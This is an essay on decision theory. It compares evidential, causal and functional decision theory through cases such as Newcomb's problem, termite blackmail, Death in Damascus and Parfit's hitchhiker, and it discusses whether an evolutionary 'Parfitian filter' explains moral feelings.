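Comparing two imaginary groups of 200 prisoners, one that never pays and one that always does, shows why an evidentialist pays. In each group, the coin lands heads for 100 prisoners and tails for 100, and the lights come up exactly as often as expected from the odds.

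| | Never pay | Always pay |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights that prisoners see after tails | 180 | 189 |
| Red lights that prisoners see after heads | 20 | 29 |
| Share of red lights that mean torture | 90% | 86.7% |
| Prisoners whom the captors torture | 100 | 100 |
| Total payments | $0 | $218 |

Rigging the device adds nine red lights after tails and nine after heads. The increase is proportionally smaller after tails (from 180 to 189) than after heads (from 20 to 29), so a red light becomes weaker evidence of torture. John's probability of torture is therefore 0.9 given that he refuses and about 0.867 given that he pays. He will pay at most $2 over both rounds, so an evidentialist pays if escaping torture is worth more than about $60 to him.

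Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone with migraines whom a company warns the day before each attack. For an extra fee, the company will also send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less alarming. An evidentialist would not pay this fee, because she will have just as many migraines either way. But once a warning arrives, she would be glad to learn that she had paid. John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid earlier, in which case the red light in front of him may mean nothing.

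The calculation assumes that John learns more from a red light than that he sees red at least once. Some philosophers deny this, because he cannot tell one red light from another. On their view, his probability of torture is about 84% whether he pays or not, so he keeps the dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein avoid the dispute by adding a second coin, which makes one of the two lights bright and the other dim, so that no two of his experiences are exactly alike. All the major views about such reasoning then agree that if he sees a dim red light, the probabilities are again 0.9 and 0.867. For readers who think that someone with memory loss cannot be fully rational, Isaacs and Levinstein replace the second round with a twin who is sure to choose as John does.

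The tickle defence does not help either, because the evidence comes from what John chooses, not from any urge he feels beforehand. A ratifiability requirement would probably stop him from paying, but Isaacs and Levinstein reject such requirements, partly because these sometimes rule out every available act.

John would still pay the dollar if he gave acausal benefits less weight. If he would give $1,000,000 to escape torture, paying brings him an acausal gain of about $33,000, so he would pay even at a weight of 0.0001. The case also undermines the evidentialist's appeal to average winnings, since the prisoners who pay are poorer and their captors torture just as many of them. It has less force against someone who chooses a whole policy before the first light, when his chance of torture is 50% under either policy. Even by EEV, he would plan never to pay.

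An evidentialist may also pay to remain ignorant for a better reason than John's. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem will show you what is in the opaque box unless you pay her $1. If you see the contents, you will take both boxes either way, and the predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If you stay ignorant, you will take one box and probably find a million dollars. Paying therefore stops your later self from making a choice you now regard as a mistake. Isaacs and Levinstein find this troublesome for EDT, but less so than John's payment, which does not affect any later decision.

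### The termite letter again

The termite letter works in a similar way. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an early version in which a researcher demands $100 million from a wealthy artificial agent that trades on the stock market. The terms are the same, but with a scandal in place of the termites. An agent that follows EDT pays, although paying doesn't affect whether there is a scandal.

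Suppose that 1,000 homeowners would pay the termite blackmailer and 1,000 would refuse, and that 100 houses in each group have termites. The payers receive 900 letters, all at houses without termites, and pay $900,000. The refusers receive 100 letters, all at houses with termites, and pay nothing. Both groups suffer the same termite damage. A homeowner who gets a letter is right to think that paying would be excellent news, but being a payer changes only which houses get letters.

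Yudkowsky and Soares point out that ratifiability does not stop an evidentialist from paying here. Even if she already knows that she will pay, refusing would still mean that she has termites. They also explain that causalists and followers of FDT both refuse, but for different reasons. If a man whose house has termites refuses, both agree that he would still have termites if he had paid, but the causalist thinks the letter would still have come and he would be $1,000 poorer, while the follower of FDT thinks the predictor would not have sent the letter.

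Isaacs and Levinstein think this case supports Lewis's charge, but that John's case supports it more strongly. John's case relies on his ordinary knowledge that he tends to do the same thing in the same situation, rather than on an exotic predictor. He also interferes with the signal himself.

### News about what an act would achieve

Causalists can ignore news that they should heed. *Egan and Agents* discusses a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Since Paul thinks he is probably not a psychopath, a causalist calculates that pressing would probably get him what he wants. But if he presses, he will have strong evidence that he has just killed himself. *Egan and Agents* applies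 Lewis's ostrich metaphor to the causalist, who also seems to be ignoring bad news.

Gallow's answer is to separate two kinds of news. An act may indicate how good the world already is, as taking one box does, and he thinks you should ignore that. It may also indicate how much good the act itself would do, as pressing the button does, and he thinks you should take that into account. For two acts *A* and *B*, he defines the improvement you would expect from *A* if you learned that you were doing *A*:

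$$I_A(A,B)=\sum_K P(K\mid A)\,\big[V(K,A)-V(K,B)\big].$$

The bracketed term is how much better *A* is than *B* when the facts outside your influence are *K*. You score *B* the same way, using the probabilities that *B* would justify, and choose the act with the higher score.

In *Death in Damascus*, you must travel to Aleppo or Damascus. Death has predicted which city you will choose and is waiting there, and you will die if you go to the city where he is. He leans towards predicting Damascus, so the probability that he is in the city you choose is 90% if you go to Damascus but only 60% if you go to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 and death 0.

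If *a* is your probability of going to Aleppo, the causal expected values are 9 − 5*a* for Aleppo and 1 + 5*a* for Damascus. Aleppo is better when *a* is below 0.8, and Damascus is better when it is above. As you settle on either city, the other starts to look safer. Gallow objects that you could have foreseen this, because you already knew what going to Aleppo would indicate about Death and should have taken it into account before choosing.

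On Gallow's theory, you first suppose that you are going to Aleppo. You then expect a value of 4 there and think that Damascus would have given you 6, so the improvement is −2. If you suppose instead that you are going to Damascus, you expect 1 there and think that Aleppo would have given you 9, so the improvement is −8. Both acts bring bad news, but the news about Damascus is worse, so you should go to Aleppo, no matter how likely you thought you were to go there.

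An evidentialist also goes to Aleppo, since your chance of survival is 40% given that you go there and 10% given that you go to Damascus. The theories agree because exactly one city is safe wherever Death is waiting. Your choice can be evidence about whether you will end up in the safe city, but not about how many cities are safe. In Gallow's game show, by contrast, opening both doors gets you $10,000 more than opening one, whether or not the million is there. Opening both scores +$10,000 and opening one scores −$10,000, so you open both.

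Gallow also reverses the story, so that your fairy godmother has left a cake in the city where she predicted you would go, with the same probabilities as before. On causal decision theory, you should go to Aleppo if you start out more than 80% confident that you will, even though your chance of cake would be 90% if you went to Damascus. On Gallow's theory, you should go to Damascus, because if cake is worth 10, the improvement scores are 8 for Damascus and 2 for Aleppo.

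His theory is closer to CDT than the talk of news suggests. When there are only two acts, it ranks them as a causalist would if she thought she was equally likely to choose either. It therefore never favours a dominated act in such cases, and it gives no weight to the million in Newcomb's problem.

Choices among three or more acts are harder. Suppose you must take one of three boxes, *P*, *Q* or *R*, and a predictor is right 80% of the time, with her mistakes split evenly between the other two boxes. If she predicted *P*, she put $50 in *R*. If she predicted *Q*, she put $150 in *P*, and if she predicted *R*, she put $100 in *Q*. Compared in pairs, *P* scores 115 more than *Q*, *Q* scores 80 more than *R*, and *R* scores 15 more than *P*. If you followed these scores, you would prefer *P* to *Q*, *Q* to *R*, and *R* to *P*, which Gallow considers irrational. On his view, you should respond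 to the strongest reasons and drop any weaker one that would complete a cycle. This ranks *P* first, *Q* second and *R* last.

The procedure comes from a method for counting votes, and it seems less like a basic principle of rational choice than comparing two acts did. Gallow acknowledges that it can lead you to choose a dominated act in some unusual cases. Still, his distinction explains why ignoring the evidence seems reckless in Paul's case but sensible in Coco's. When Coco abstains, he learns nothing about how much good abstaining does, because he already knows it does none.

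### Objective value

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells also reject the rule that you should never choose a dominated act, although they take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In their counterexample, you press a white or a black button and receive whatever is in the matching box. A predictor has put $100 in the box she expects you not to choose. You get an extra $5 for using your right hand, but she predicts correctly 90% of the time when you use your right hand and only 50% of the time when you use your left. Pressing a button with your right hand always pays $5 more than pressing the same button with your left. But you can expect $15 if you use your right hand and $50 if you use your left, and Spencer and Wells think you should use your left.

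Someone who wants to take both boxes therefore needs an argument that does not rest on dominance. Theirs uses the *actual value* of an act, which is the value of the outcome that would result if you chose it. You often cannot know which act has the highest actual value. Suppose the middle one of three boxes holds $9, and of the other two, one holds $10 and the other nothing. Taking the $10 would be objectively best, but since you do not know where it is, it is rational to take the $9. In Newcomb's problem you do know which act is best, even though you do not know how much you will get. Their argument runs as follows:

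1. If you can know that an act has the highest actual value, and could still know it on the supposition that you choose that act, then rationality requires you to choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem, you can know this about taking both boxes.
3. So rationality requires you to take both boxes.

The supposition in the first premise excludes cases like the button example. In that example, you may be confident that the $100 is in the white box, but you lose that confidence once you suppose that you will choose white.

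Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue for a more general conflict between EDT and the view that acts have objective values. If acts have such values, it should always be permissible to choose an act that you are certain has the highest one. But if EDT is also true, it sometimes isn't. They think Newcomb's problem alone doesn't establish the conflict, so they rely on the claim that anyone can build a Newcomb-like case around objective value. To resolve the conflict, one of them is inclined to deny that acts have objective values, and the other to reject EDT.

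Spencer and Wells think it is a serious drawback to deny that there is an objectively best act, because evidentialists and causalists usually agree that there is one. Ahmed suggested to them that evidentialists could instead measure objective value differently. An act's *e-actual value* is the value you would expect it to have if you knew every fact about which your choice gives you no evidence. Your choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box, so the box's contents are not among those facts, and taking one box has the higher e-actual value.

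Spencer and Wells reply with another case involving a predictor. You may take an envelope with $40 or one of two boxes. The predictor has put $100 in whichever box she expects you to leave, or $50 in each if she expects you to take the envelope. If box A in fact holds the $100, taking it seems plainly to be the objectively best choice. But your choice is evidence about what the boxes hold, so the envelope has the highest e-actual value. This reply is convincing, because e-actual value still depends on what your choices indicate to you, and an objective value should not.

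Evidentialists can instead question what "would result" means. Price and Liu recount that Dummett, who favoured taking one box, distrusted ordinary "would" conditionals in such cases. He thought that our usual ways of deciding what would have happened fail when a regularity runs counter to ordinary causal ones. If he was right, we cannot assume that the million would still be there if a one-boxer took both. But this answer creates a problem in the envelope case, where an evidentialist who lets the contents vary with the choice has to say that taking box A would probably yield nothing, even though box A holds $100.

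### Which theories the objections reach

The objection from objective value applies to more theories than EDT. In *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, Schwarz imagines a Newcomb problem whose prizes are amounts of moral good. The agent wants exactly what morality values and knows that taking both boxes would produce the better result. Under EDT, it is irrational for her to do what she knows she morally ought to do. Schwarz points out that the same is true under timeless decision theory and every other theory on which you should take one box.

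| Objection | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Coco gives up chocolate for nothing | Applies, unless his craving removes the correlation | Does not apply |
| John pays to make red lights less alarming | Applies | Does not apply |
| The homeowner pays the termite blackmailer | Applies | Does not apply |
| One-boxers choose an act that they know has less actual value | Applies | Applies |

FDT avoids the first three objections because the hidden state, the coin and the termites do not depend on anyone's decision procedure. Someone who gives acausal benefits equal weight can therefore answer Lewis by counting only the benefits that depend on their decision procedure. An evidentialist cannot give this answer, because EDT gives full weight to any correlation that remains after she accounts for the rest of her evidence.

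Vassend raises a further problem for EDT that doesn't involve predictors or hidden causes. In the example, your computer works most of the time, and you don't know how to repair it. It seems that leaving it alone won't change its chance of working and that meddling will lower it. But under EDT, your overall probability that it will work is an average over the things you might do. If you might meddle, and meddling would lower that probability, then learning that you will leave the computer alone must raise it. An evidentialist still makes the right decision, because the computer is more likely to work given that she leaves it alone. But Vassend objects that she can't reach that decision by the natural reasoning that doing nothing won't change the computer's chance of working and anything else would lower it.

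The objection from objective value is stronger against FDT than against EDT when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. An evidentialist who sees that both are full takes both, so the objection no longer applies to her. A follower of FDT leaves the $1,000 for the sake of the million, even though she can see both. She can answer that the million would probably not be there if she were someone who takes both boxes, but then she must treat the contents of a transparent box as something her choice could still settle.

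## How an agent must represent an acausal benefit to act on it

Someone who thinks acausal benefits deserve full weight may still fail to act on them. When the time comes, he can see what he will lose by acting but no future gain from it. He will act only if something in the way he makes decisions favours doing so.

The one-cent hitchhiker in Barta's *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* faces the simplest version of this problem. He and Omega never spoke, so he has promised nothing, and now that he is safe, the only effect of paying is that he loses a cent.

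He will pay only if something outweighs the cent. That could come from the probabilities he uses to compare the two acts, his values, a disposition he already has, or how he would feel about what the act shows about him.

### Different probabilities, same ends

On Barta's reading of timeless decision theory, a selfish hitchhiker compares paying with refusing by using probabilities on which people who refuse to pay never leave the desert. If he values his survival at $1,000,000, paying is worth $999,999.99 and refusing is worth nothing.

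The hitchhiker needs one set of probabilities for describing the world and another for comparing acts. He can't use his ordinary beliefs about what has happened to compare acts, because he knows that he is alive and would be wrong to expect to wake up back in the desert if he kept the cent. Barta called the probabilities in the comparison "more like beliefs than values", and they do respond to some evidence. If the hitchhiker learned that Omega rescues everyone, he would stop treating his rescue as dependent on his choice, and he would keep his cent. But these probabilities must not change when he learns that he is safe, or he would lose his reason to pay.

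Because the price is so low, he needs only a slight adjustment. He will pay if he compares the acts as though refusing meant there was more than a one in 100 million chance that he had been left behind. If he makes the full adjustment, he gives the rescue as much weight as a gain he causes, and will pay any price below the value of his life.

### An extra value

Perplexed, the commenter who pressed Barta about causal surgery, offered the rival explanation that the hitchhiker pays because he hates breaking promises. Perplexed called this aversion an "honor module" and compared it to a sex drive, which people cannot control either. Perplexed thought the aversion useful because others can see that you have it. The same explanation applies to parents, who count their children's welfare among their own ends, and to prisoners who hate to inform on a friend.

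Suppose that breaking his word would feel as bad to the hitchhiker as losing $500. Once rescued, he will pay any price below $500, however much the rescue was worth to him. If a driver wants $1,000 and can accurately predict whether he will pay, she will leave him to die, even though he would gladly have paid that much to save his life. His reluctance to break his word gives the acausal benefit the same weight as a causal one only if that reluctance happens to grow with the value of the rescue.

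Barta's case is also awkward for Perplexed because the hitchhiker made no promise. To explain the payment to Omega, honour would have to cover debts that nobody agreed to, or the hitchhiker would have to care about Omega, as in the explanation that Barta rejected. Perplexed denied proposing that the hitchhiker liked the driver. But another reader saw nothing odd in liking the driver, and guessed that people would have come to like beings like Omega if they had evolved alongside them.

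### A disposition

The philosopher David Gauthier attributed the benefit to an agent's general way of choosing. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier 1983) describes a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Each wins $2 if both show heads and $1 if both show tails. If only one shows heads, that player loses $3 and the other wins $3. An egoist shows tails, because tails pays more whatever the other player does. A *conditional cooperator* shows heads if she expects the other player to, and tails otherwise.

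If players can read each other's intentions, two conditional cooperators win $2 each, while an egoist never wins more than $1. A conditional cooperator gives up a dollar by not exploiting her partner, but an egoist would not have found a partner willing to show heads. Gauthier concluded that egoism is self-defeating because an egoist has worse opportunities, even though he makes the most of them.

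Gauthier acknowledged that this depends on how well cooperators can recognise each other. Suppose half the population are conditional cooperators and half are egoists. When two cooperators meet, they recognise each other with probability *s* and otherwise both show tails. When a cooperator meets an egoist, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability *e*. A cooperator's average winnings are then 1 + 0.5*s* − 2*e* dollars, and an egoist's are 1 + *e*. The cooperator does better only if *s* is more than six times *e*. If she recognises 90% of her fellow cooperators, egoists must fool her less than 15% of the time.

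A later example, from Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994), is closer to the hitchhiker's situation. You and I are farmers. I want your help with my harvest next week, in return for my help with yours a week after that. I am about to sell my farm and retire to Florida, so my reputation does not matter to me, and I don't care what happens to you. Once you have helped me, helping you would be only a burden to me. But you can tell whether I am sincere, and I can't sincerely assure you that I will do something I expect to have no good reason to do. If I consider only the future effects of each act, I will harvest alone.

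Gauthier argues that I have a different reason to help you, which is that helping belongs to the best *course of action* I can choose. It would be better still to give you a sincere assurance and then break it, but I cannot choose that as a single plan, because an assurance is not sincere if I already intend to break it. An objector might grant that I have this reason but say that a stronger reason, to save myself the work, will later outweigh it. Gauthier replies that I could foresee this, and then could not give you a sincere assurance.

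It is less clear how such a disposition works in a person's mind. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) finds two accounts in Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*. In the first, the disposition is a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion from hypnosis, that makes a person cooperate even when she would rather not, so she does not cooperate voluntarily. In the second, it is a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. She then cooperates voluntarily, but nothing constrains her, because she is doing what she most wants. MacIntosh favours the second account, which turns the disposition into an extra value like Perplexed's.

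MacIntosh thinks these are the only options, but he assumes that each player's choice is independent of the other's. A hitchhiker who uses Barta's probabilities pays voluntarily and without a new preference. He wants only to survive and keep his money, and he pays because he compares paying and surviving with refusing and dying.

### Parfit's reply to Gauthier

Even if a disposition explains why the hitchhiker pays, it may not make paying rational. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) argues against Gauthier that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and still irrational to act on it, a view he had already taken of his own hitchhiker case.

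In one of Parfit's examples, you and I are alone on a desert island, and neither of us can hide our intentions. You keep threatening to explode a bomb unless I obey you. To avoid becoming your slave, I make myself into someone who ignores threats. Then, in a careless moment, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational to ignore this threat. He later held that it would be rational only if I still had reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made my life go better.

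Parfit therefore adds that the disposition once saved my life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. I have gained from the disposition overall, so on Gauthier's revised view I should still refuse you the coconut and die. Gauthier could avoid this by saying that a disposition makes an act rational only while it is good for you to have it. But trustworthiness, which is useful when you make an agreement, may be only a burden by the time you have to keep it. The hitchhiker, for example, has already benefited from his disposition by the time he owes the cent.

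In another example, from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who knows what the drug does, sees that threats are now useless. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The fire does nothing to drive the robber away. On Gauthier's view, this is still rational, because it results from a disposition that was useful to have.

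Gauthier also argues that people do better if they accept his view of rationality. Parfit answers that a useful belief can be false. A demon might reward people for believing that someone acts rationally only if he is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, but the reward would not make the belief true.

Parfit's examples are convincing against the general claim that a useful disposition makes the resulting acts rational, but less convincing against paying Omega. The robber leaves because of the drug, whether or not any manuscripts burn, so burning them is just what Parfit calls an unwelcome side-effect. But Omega rescues the hitchhiker because he will pay, and never rescues anyone who then refuses. Someone who pays for that reason has no similar reason to burn manuscripts. Parfit could still say that the hitchhiker is already safe and that paying only makes him a cent poorer. The disagreement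 is then about whether the rescue varies with his choice, and pointing to his disposition does not settle that.

### How the act makes him feel about himself

The hitchhiker might also pay because he would hate what refusing showed about him. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, distinguish the utility of an act's outcome from its *diagnostic utility*, which is the pleasure or pain of learning something about yourself from the act. Their formula for an act with outcome *x* is

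$$\text{total utility}=u(x,\theta)+\lambda\sum_{\theta}V(\theta)\,\big[f(\theta\mid x)-f(\theta)\big].$$

*θ* is a disposition that you are unsure about, such as how trustworthy you are, and *u* is the ordinary utility of the outcome. *V*(*θ*) is how good or bad you would feel if you learned your *θ* for certain. *f* gives your probabilities for *θ*, and the bracket is how much your choice changes them. *λ* is the weight you give to this kind of utility. Prelec and Bodner assume that the disposition influences your choice even though you cannot discover it by introspection.

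Each term in the sum is a change in confidence multiplied by a value, as in the acausal part of an act's value, and *λ* has the same role as the weight *w*. But the act *causes* the pleasure or pain, so a causalist can count it in full without giving any weight to the good fortune that the act indicates.

Suppose the hitchhiker is 50% confident that he is trustworthy. Learning for certain that he is would be worth $10 to him, and learning that he is not would be worth nothing. Prelec and Bodner require people to interpret their own acts correctly. They point out that giving 25 cents to charity is poor evidence of altruism, because even a selfish person might give that much to feel generous. Similarly, almost anyone would pay Omega a cent, so paying leaves the hitchhiker's confidence at 50%. But suppose refusing to pay so little would reduce it to 10%. Refusing then lowers his self-esteem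 by an amount worth 4*λ* dollars to him and saves him one cent, so he pays if *λ* is above 0.0025.

*A Response to Prelec* lists similar cases, including a Calvinist tempted by one pleasurable sin and a former smoker tempted by one cigarette. Each would enjoy the outcome, as the hitchhiker would enjoy keeping his cent, but would dislike what the choice revealed.

Prelec and Bodner describe three reasons for caring about the evidence your actions give about your traits. You may care about the trait itself, for example because you want to have a good heart. You may care about what the trait will bring, such as a successful career if you turn out to be persevering. Or you may care because people like you probably share the trait, as when a voter sees her own vote as a sign that others will turn out too. They call this third motive "magical" because it feels as though your act makes other people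 act.

None of these motives makes the rescue itself a reason to pay. The hitchhiker already knows he was rescued, so he can learn from his choice only what sort of person he is. If he is certain that Omega is never wrong, he already knows from the rescue that he will pay. He may still pay because he fears what refusing would show about him, but the strength of that fear depends on his self-esteem rather than on the value of his life.

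### Why it has to "feel different"

Barta accepted that few people who repay a rescuer calculate what a predictor would have done. Barta wrote that people need not recognise an acausal link as one, but that it must "feel different" to motivate them. Perplexed complained that this did not explain who feels the difference, what the link feels different from, or what motivates them.

Barta answered that the agent has the feeling and that the feeling moves the agent to act. A parent, for example, cares for her child out of love. She does just what she would do if she cared only about herself and gave acausal benefits their full weight. Barta added that feelings of this kind, taken together, differ from other feelings.

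Barta says little about what the feeling differs from, but clarifies it with another remark, that moral reasoning must not give way when someone points out that the act will bring you no benefit. If the hitchhiker treated paying like any other purchase, he would ask what he was getting for his cent, find that he was getting nothing, and keep it. If he is grateful, he can ask the same question and still pay. Drescher thought that people who respond to an acausal link without recognising it tend to feel that the other person *deserves* good treatment.

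Barta compared this to sweetness. Natural selection favoured a taste for sweet food because such food supplies energy quickly, but people notice the taste rather than the energy. Someone who receives nutrients through a drip gets the energy without tasting anything. Barta thought a creature would need a very different kind of mind to feel the gain in energy directly.

The comparison explains how a feeling could make people respond to a benefit they never think about. But people also enjoy artificial sweeteners that contain almost no energy, because they respond to the taste. Similarly, a hitchhiker who pays out of gratitude might pay even when no benefit depends on it. So even if acausal benefits explain why people have the feeling, it works like one of Perplexed's values when they decide.

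### The stranger who never rescued anyone

An observer cannot tell from the hitchhiker's payment to Omega why he made it. Barta called the selfish and the caring explanations "observationally equivalent", and listed other motives that would also lead the hitchhiker to pay, including fear of hellfire and simply liking to give money to beings like Omega. Omega's prediction depends only on whether he pays, so his motive does not affect whether he is rescued.

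A different case can distinguish some of them. One of Barta's readers imagined a second predictor, "Nomega", who was not in the desert, never gave anyone a lift, and now asks the hitchhiker for a cent. A hitchhiker who cares about the welfare of predictors has as much reason to pay Nomega as Omega, while one who pays only for the sake of an acausal benefit refuses. Nomega must also be someone who would not have rescued him under any circumstances, because a hitchhiker who chooses a whole policy might pay someone who would have helped if things had gone differently.

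The reader applied the test to parents. If a mother makes sacrifices for her child that her own parents never made for her, the better explanation is that she values the child. Barta agreed, as far as Barta understood the argument, and attributed the first such sacrifice to a random change in psychology. Barta's two explanations are therefore equivalent only in cases like the original one.

To distinguish acausal reasoning from gratitude, we can use a driver who rescues everyone she finds, whether or not they will pay. The hitchhiker has reason to be grateful for her kindness, but his rescue did not depend on whether he would pay. The Nomega case does not distinguish the two, because a grateful person owes Nomega nothing either.

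| What moves him to pay | Omega | Nomega | The driver who rescues everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities on which refusing goes with dying | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| Dislike of breaking promises | Pay only if he promised | Pay only if he promised | Pay only if he promised |
| Care for whoever is asking | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Gratitude to whoever rescued him | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| A disposition to cooperate with cooperators | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
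| Fear of seeming ungrateful to himself | Pay | Refuse | Pay |

The last three rows are the same because gratitude, a cooperative disposition and concern for his self-image may all depend on whether the other person helped him. These two tests therefore cannot tell them apart. To identify concern for his self-image, we would have to change what he believes the act reveals. For example, if he became convinced that ungrateful people are as likely to pay as grateful ones, refusing would no longer damage his self-image.

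The test also has to allow for mistakes. Someone who pays Nomega may think that Nomega might have helped, or may feel grateful out of habit. His payment would show that he tracks acausal benefits inaccurately, but the feeling could still have originally been connected to them, just as sweetness is connected to energy even though people drink diet cola.

### Simplicity and revealed preference

Barta preferred the selfish explanation because it doesn't require assuming that the hitchhiker values Omega's gain. It does require the hitchhiker's decision theory to be one that leads to rescue, but Barta didn't consider this an extra assumption, since anyone who wakes up safe must have passed Omega's test.

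Perplexed replied with a different appeal to simplicity, arguing that ordinary utility theory does not need acausal links. Barta pointed out that neither explanation mentions such links. Perplexed then accepted that simplicity favoured neither side, but Barta still counted the additional value against Perplexed.

Barta's count looks too generous to the selfish explanation. Saying that the hitchhiker has *some* decision theory that gets him rescued does not specify how he decides. Barta counted people who "simply feel grateful" among those who pass the test, so the limit is compatible with the values it was supposed to make unnecessary. To compete with Perplexed's explanation, Barta needs to name a particular decision theory, and a rule for when to adjust the probabilities would make that theory more complex. But Perplexed needs separate values for promises, children and informing on friends.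 If a single rule about acausal benefits correctly predicted what people do in all these cases, it could well be the simpler explanation.

They also argued over *revealed preference*, the economists' method of inferring what people want from what they choose. Perplexed thought it could measure how much parents value their children, but that a selfish utility function hidden behind an unusual decision theory would be hard to measure even in principle. Barta replied that the same actions can come from different combinations of values and beliefs. Perplexed eventually suspected that both had misunderstood the term and gave up the argument.

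Barta is right about any finite list of choices, if we may invent values freely. A hitchhiker could value paying exactly those predictors whose help depended on his payment, and his choices would then match those of a selfish man who counts acausal benefits. But such a value seems made to fit the cases. If we consider only ordinary values like honour and gratitude, we can learn a good deal about whether he counts acausal benefits by varying the price and the predictor's accuracy.

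Suppose the predictor is right with probability *R*, whether the hitchhiker would pay or refuse, and his life is worth $1,000,000. If he gives the rescue equal weight through his probabilities, as under FDT, the most he should pay is

$$\frac{2R-1}{R}\times \$1{,}000{,}000.$$

The selfish man will pay up to about $990,000 when the predictor is 99% accurate, about $39,000 when she is 51% accurate, and nothing when she is guessing. A man whose honour is worth $500 to him will pay up to $500 in all three cases if he has given his word. Both would pay Barta's price of one cent whenever the predictor is any good, so we can't tell them apart at that price.

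## Whether people act on acausal benefits

Varying the price and the predictor's accuracy would tell us a good deal about a hitchhiker's motives, but nobody can run that experiment on people stranded in a desert, so the evidence about real people is less direct. Part of it is an evolutionary argument about how gratitude and similar feelings arose. The rest comes mostly from experiments in which students could act in a way that indicated a good outcome without causing it, or cooperate with a partner they could not influence.

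### The Parfitian filter

In *Good and Real*, Drescher suggests that people already act on acausal links without describing them that way. His examples are the inclination to take one box in Newcomb's problem, which you can feel even if you end up taking both, and the inclination to treat others well to your own disadvantage. He thinks both are responses to a link between means and end that is not causal. Noticing this link makes us more inclined to act, as noticing a means to an end should. Drescher speculates that natural selection favoured minds that act on such links without requiring them to be causal. People who don't recognise the link feel instead that others deserve to be treated well or, in the case of retribution, badly. Revenge resembles the hitchhiker's payment because it comes too late to prevent the injury, yet people with a reputation for it may suffer fewer injuries.

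*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* suggests how selection could have led people to act on acausal benefits. Barta calls a situation like the hitchhiker's a *Parfitian filter*, because only minds disposed to pay come out of it. Suppose 1% of a population would pay a driver after a rescue. Drivers rescue 90% of the people who would pay and 10% of those who would not, and children inherit their parents' disposition. After one generation crosses the desert, payers make up about 8% of the survivors. If their descendants face the same ordeal, the share rises to 45% after the second generation and 88% after the third. These people don't have to understand why paying is a good policy, as long as they feel that they should pay. Barta thinks moral intuitions began as feelings of this kind.

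Barta's main real-life example is parental care. An addendum to the post compares it to the hitchhiker's problem, where natural selection corresponds to Omega and the mind passed down the generations corresponds to the hitchhiker. You exist only because each of your ancestors raised a child, so minds that cared too little for their children have left no descendants to face the choice. Barta concludes that parents could in principle value only their own welfare and still look after their children, because no decision theory that led parents to neglect their children would have survived.

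The second example is the reluctance to betray a partner. People who imagine themselves in the prisoner's dilemma usually care about more than their own sentences, and they don't want to be backstabbers. Yudkowsky had argued that this makes the story a confusing illustration, since the prison terms leave out part of what the players want. Barta suggests instead that the prison terms may be all the players want. On this view, they hesitate to confess because they have inherited a way of deciding that does well in such games, and they experience its output as the feeling that betrayal is "just wrong".

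Barta also reinterprets some experiments that the psychologist Joshua Greene discussed in a dissertation on morality. Experimenters gave people moral dilemmas without the bad consequences that people usually cite, then asked them to justify their verdicts. Many kept to their verdicts but said they could not explain them. Greene took this as a sign of poor reasoning. Barta replies that someone who acts on an acausal benefit would also be unable to point to any future good from the act. That is true, but the same goes for someone who acts on simple disgust, so the experiments do little to support the filter.

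### Objections to the filter

One of Barta's readers objected that evolution is full of arms races. Whenever organisms develop a new signal, others evolve to fake it, and a hitchhiker who fools the driver does better than one who pays. If paying leaves a hitchhiker with 1% fewer descendants, and fakers get a lift as often as payers, the ratio of fakers to payers doubles about every 70 generations.

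Thought experiments stipulate that nobody can fool Omega, but human drivers can be fooled. They can get better at detecting lies as hitchhikers get better at telling them, and the result may be a mixed population in which most people are fairly honest and fairly bad at lying. The objection about faking is much weaker against the example of parents. A parent can't keep a child alive by merely seeming devoted, because a neglected child is likely to die whatever its parents appeared to feel.

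Parental care has a simpler explanation, though, as another reader pointed out. According to kin selection theory, a gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives who are likely to carry copies of it. A child inherits half of each parent's genes, so in the simplest model a gene for parental care spreads if the parent gives up less than half as much reproductive success as the child gains. Every step is causal. The parent's care keeps the child alive, and the child passes on the gene.

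The comparison with the hitchhiker also has an important flaw. Omega rescues the hitchhiker because of what the hitchhiker himself will do, but a mother's existence depends on how *her* parents behaved, and she will still have been born if she neglects her own child. The cases match only if she and her parents decide in the same way, so that if she were someone who neglected her child, her parents would have neglected her.

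Another reader doubted that any decision theory proposed so far would lead a wholly selfish parent to care for a child. The doubt seems justified for EDT and CDT, since the mother already knows that she exists. Under FDT, she has a reason to care for the child only if her parents ran the same decision procedure. She and her parents may share a temperament, but they are much less alike than two calculators working out the same sum. It is easier to believe that selection made her love her child, which is one of the values that Barta hoped to do without.

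The filter is also close to a tautology. Every living creature descends from ancestors who survived, so we could say that any mind had passed its filters. To avoid this, Barta needs the hypothesis to predict which moral feelings we will find. The natural prediction is that we feel most obliged to people whose help depended on what we would do later. Gratitude fits this prediction badly, because many people feel most grateful to helpers who wanted nothing in return.

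People also care for others when doing so brings no acausal benefit. Examples include adoptive parents and the mother who makes sacrifices that her own parents never made. One of Barta's readers also asked why some of the richest people in the world spend so much time and money on the poorest. Barta could answer that genes store a decision theory imperfectly, as the post says, so the feelings will sometimes arise where they bring no benefit. But this answer makes the hypothesis harder to test, and it still means that people act on a feeling that can arise without the benefit.

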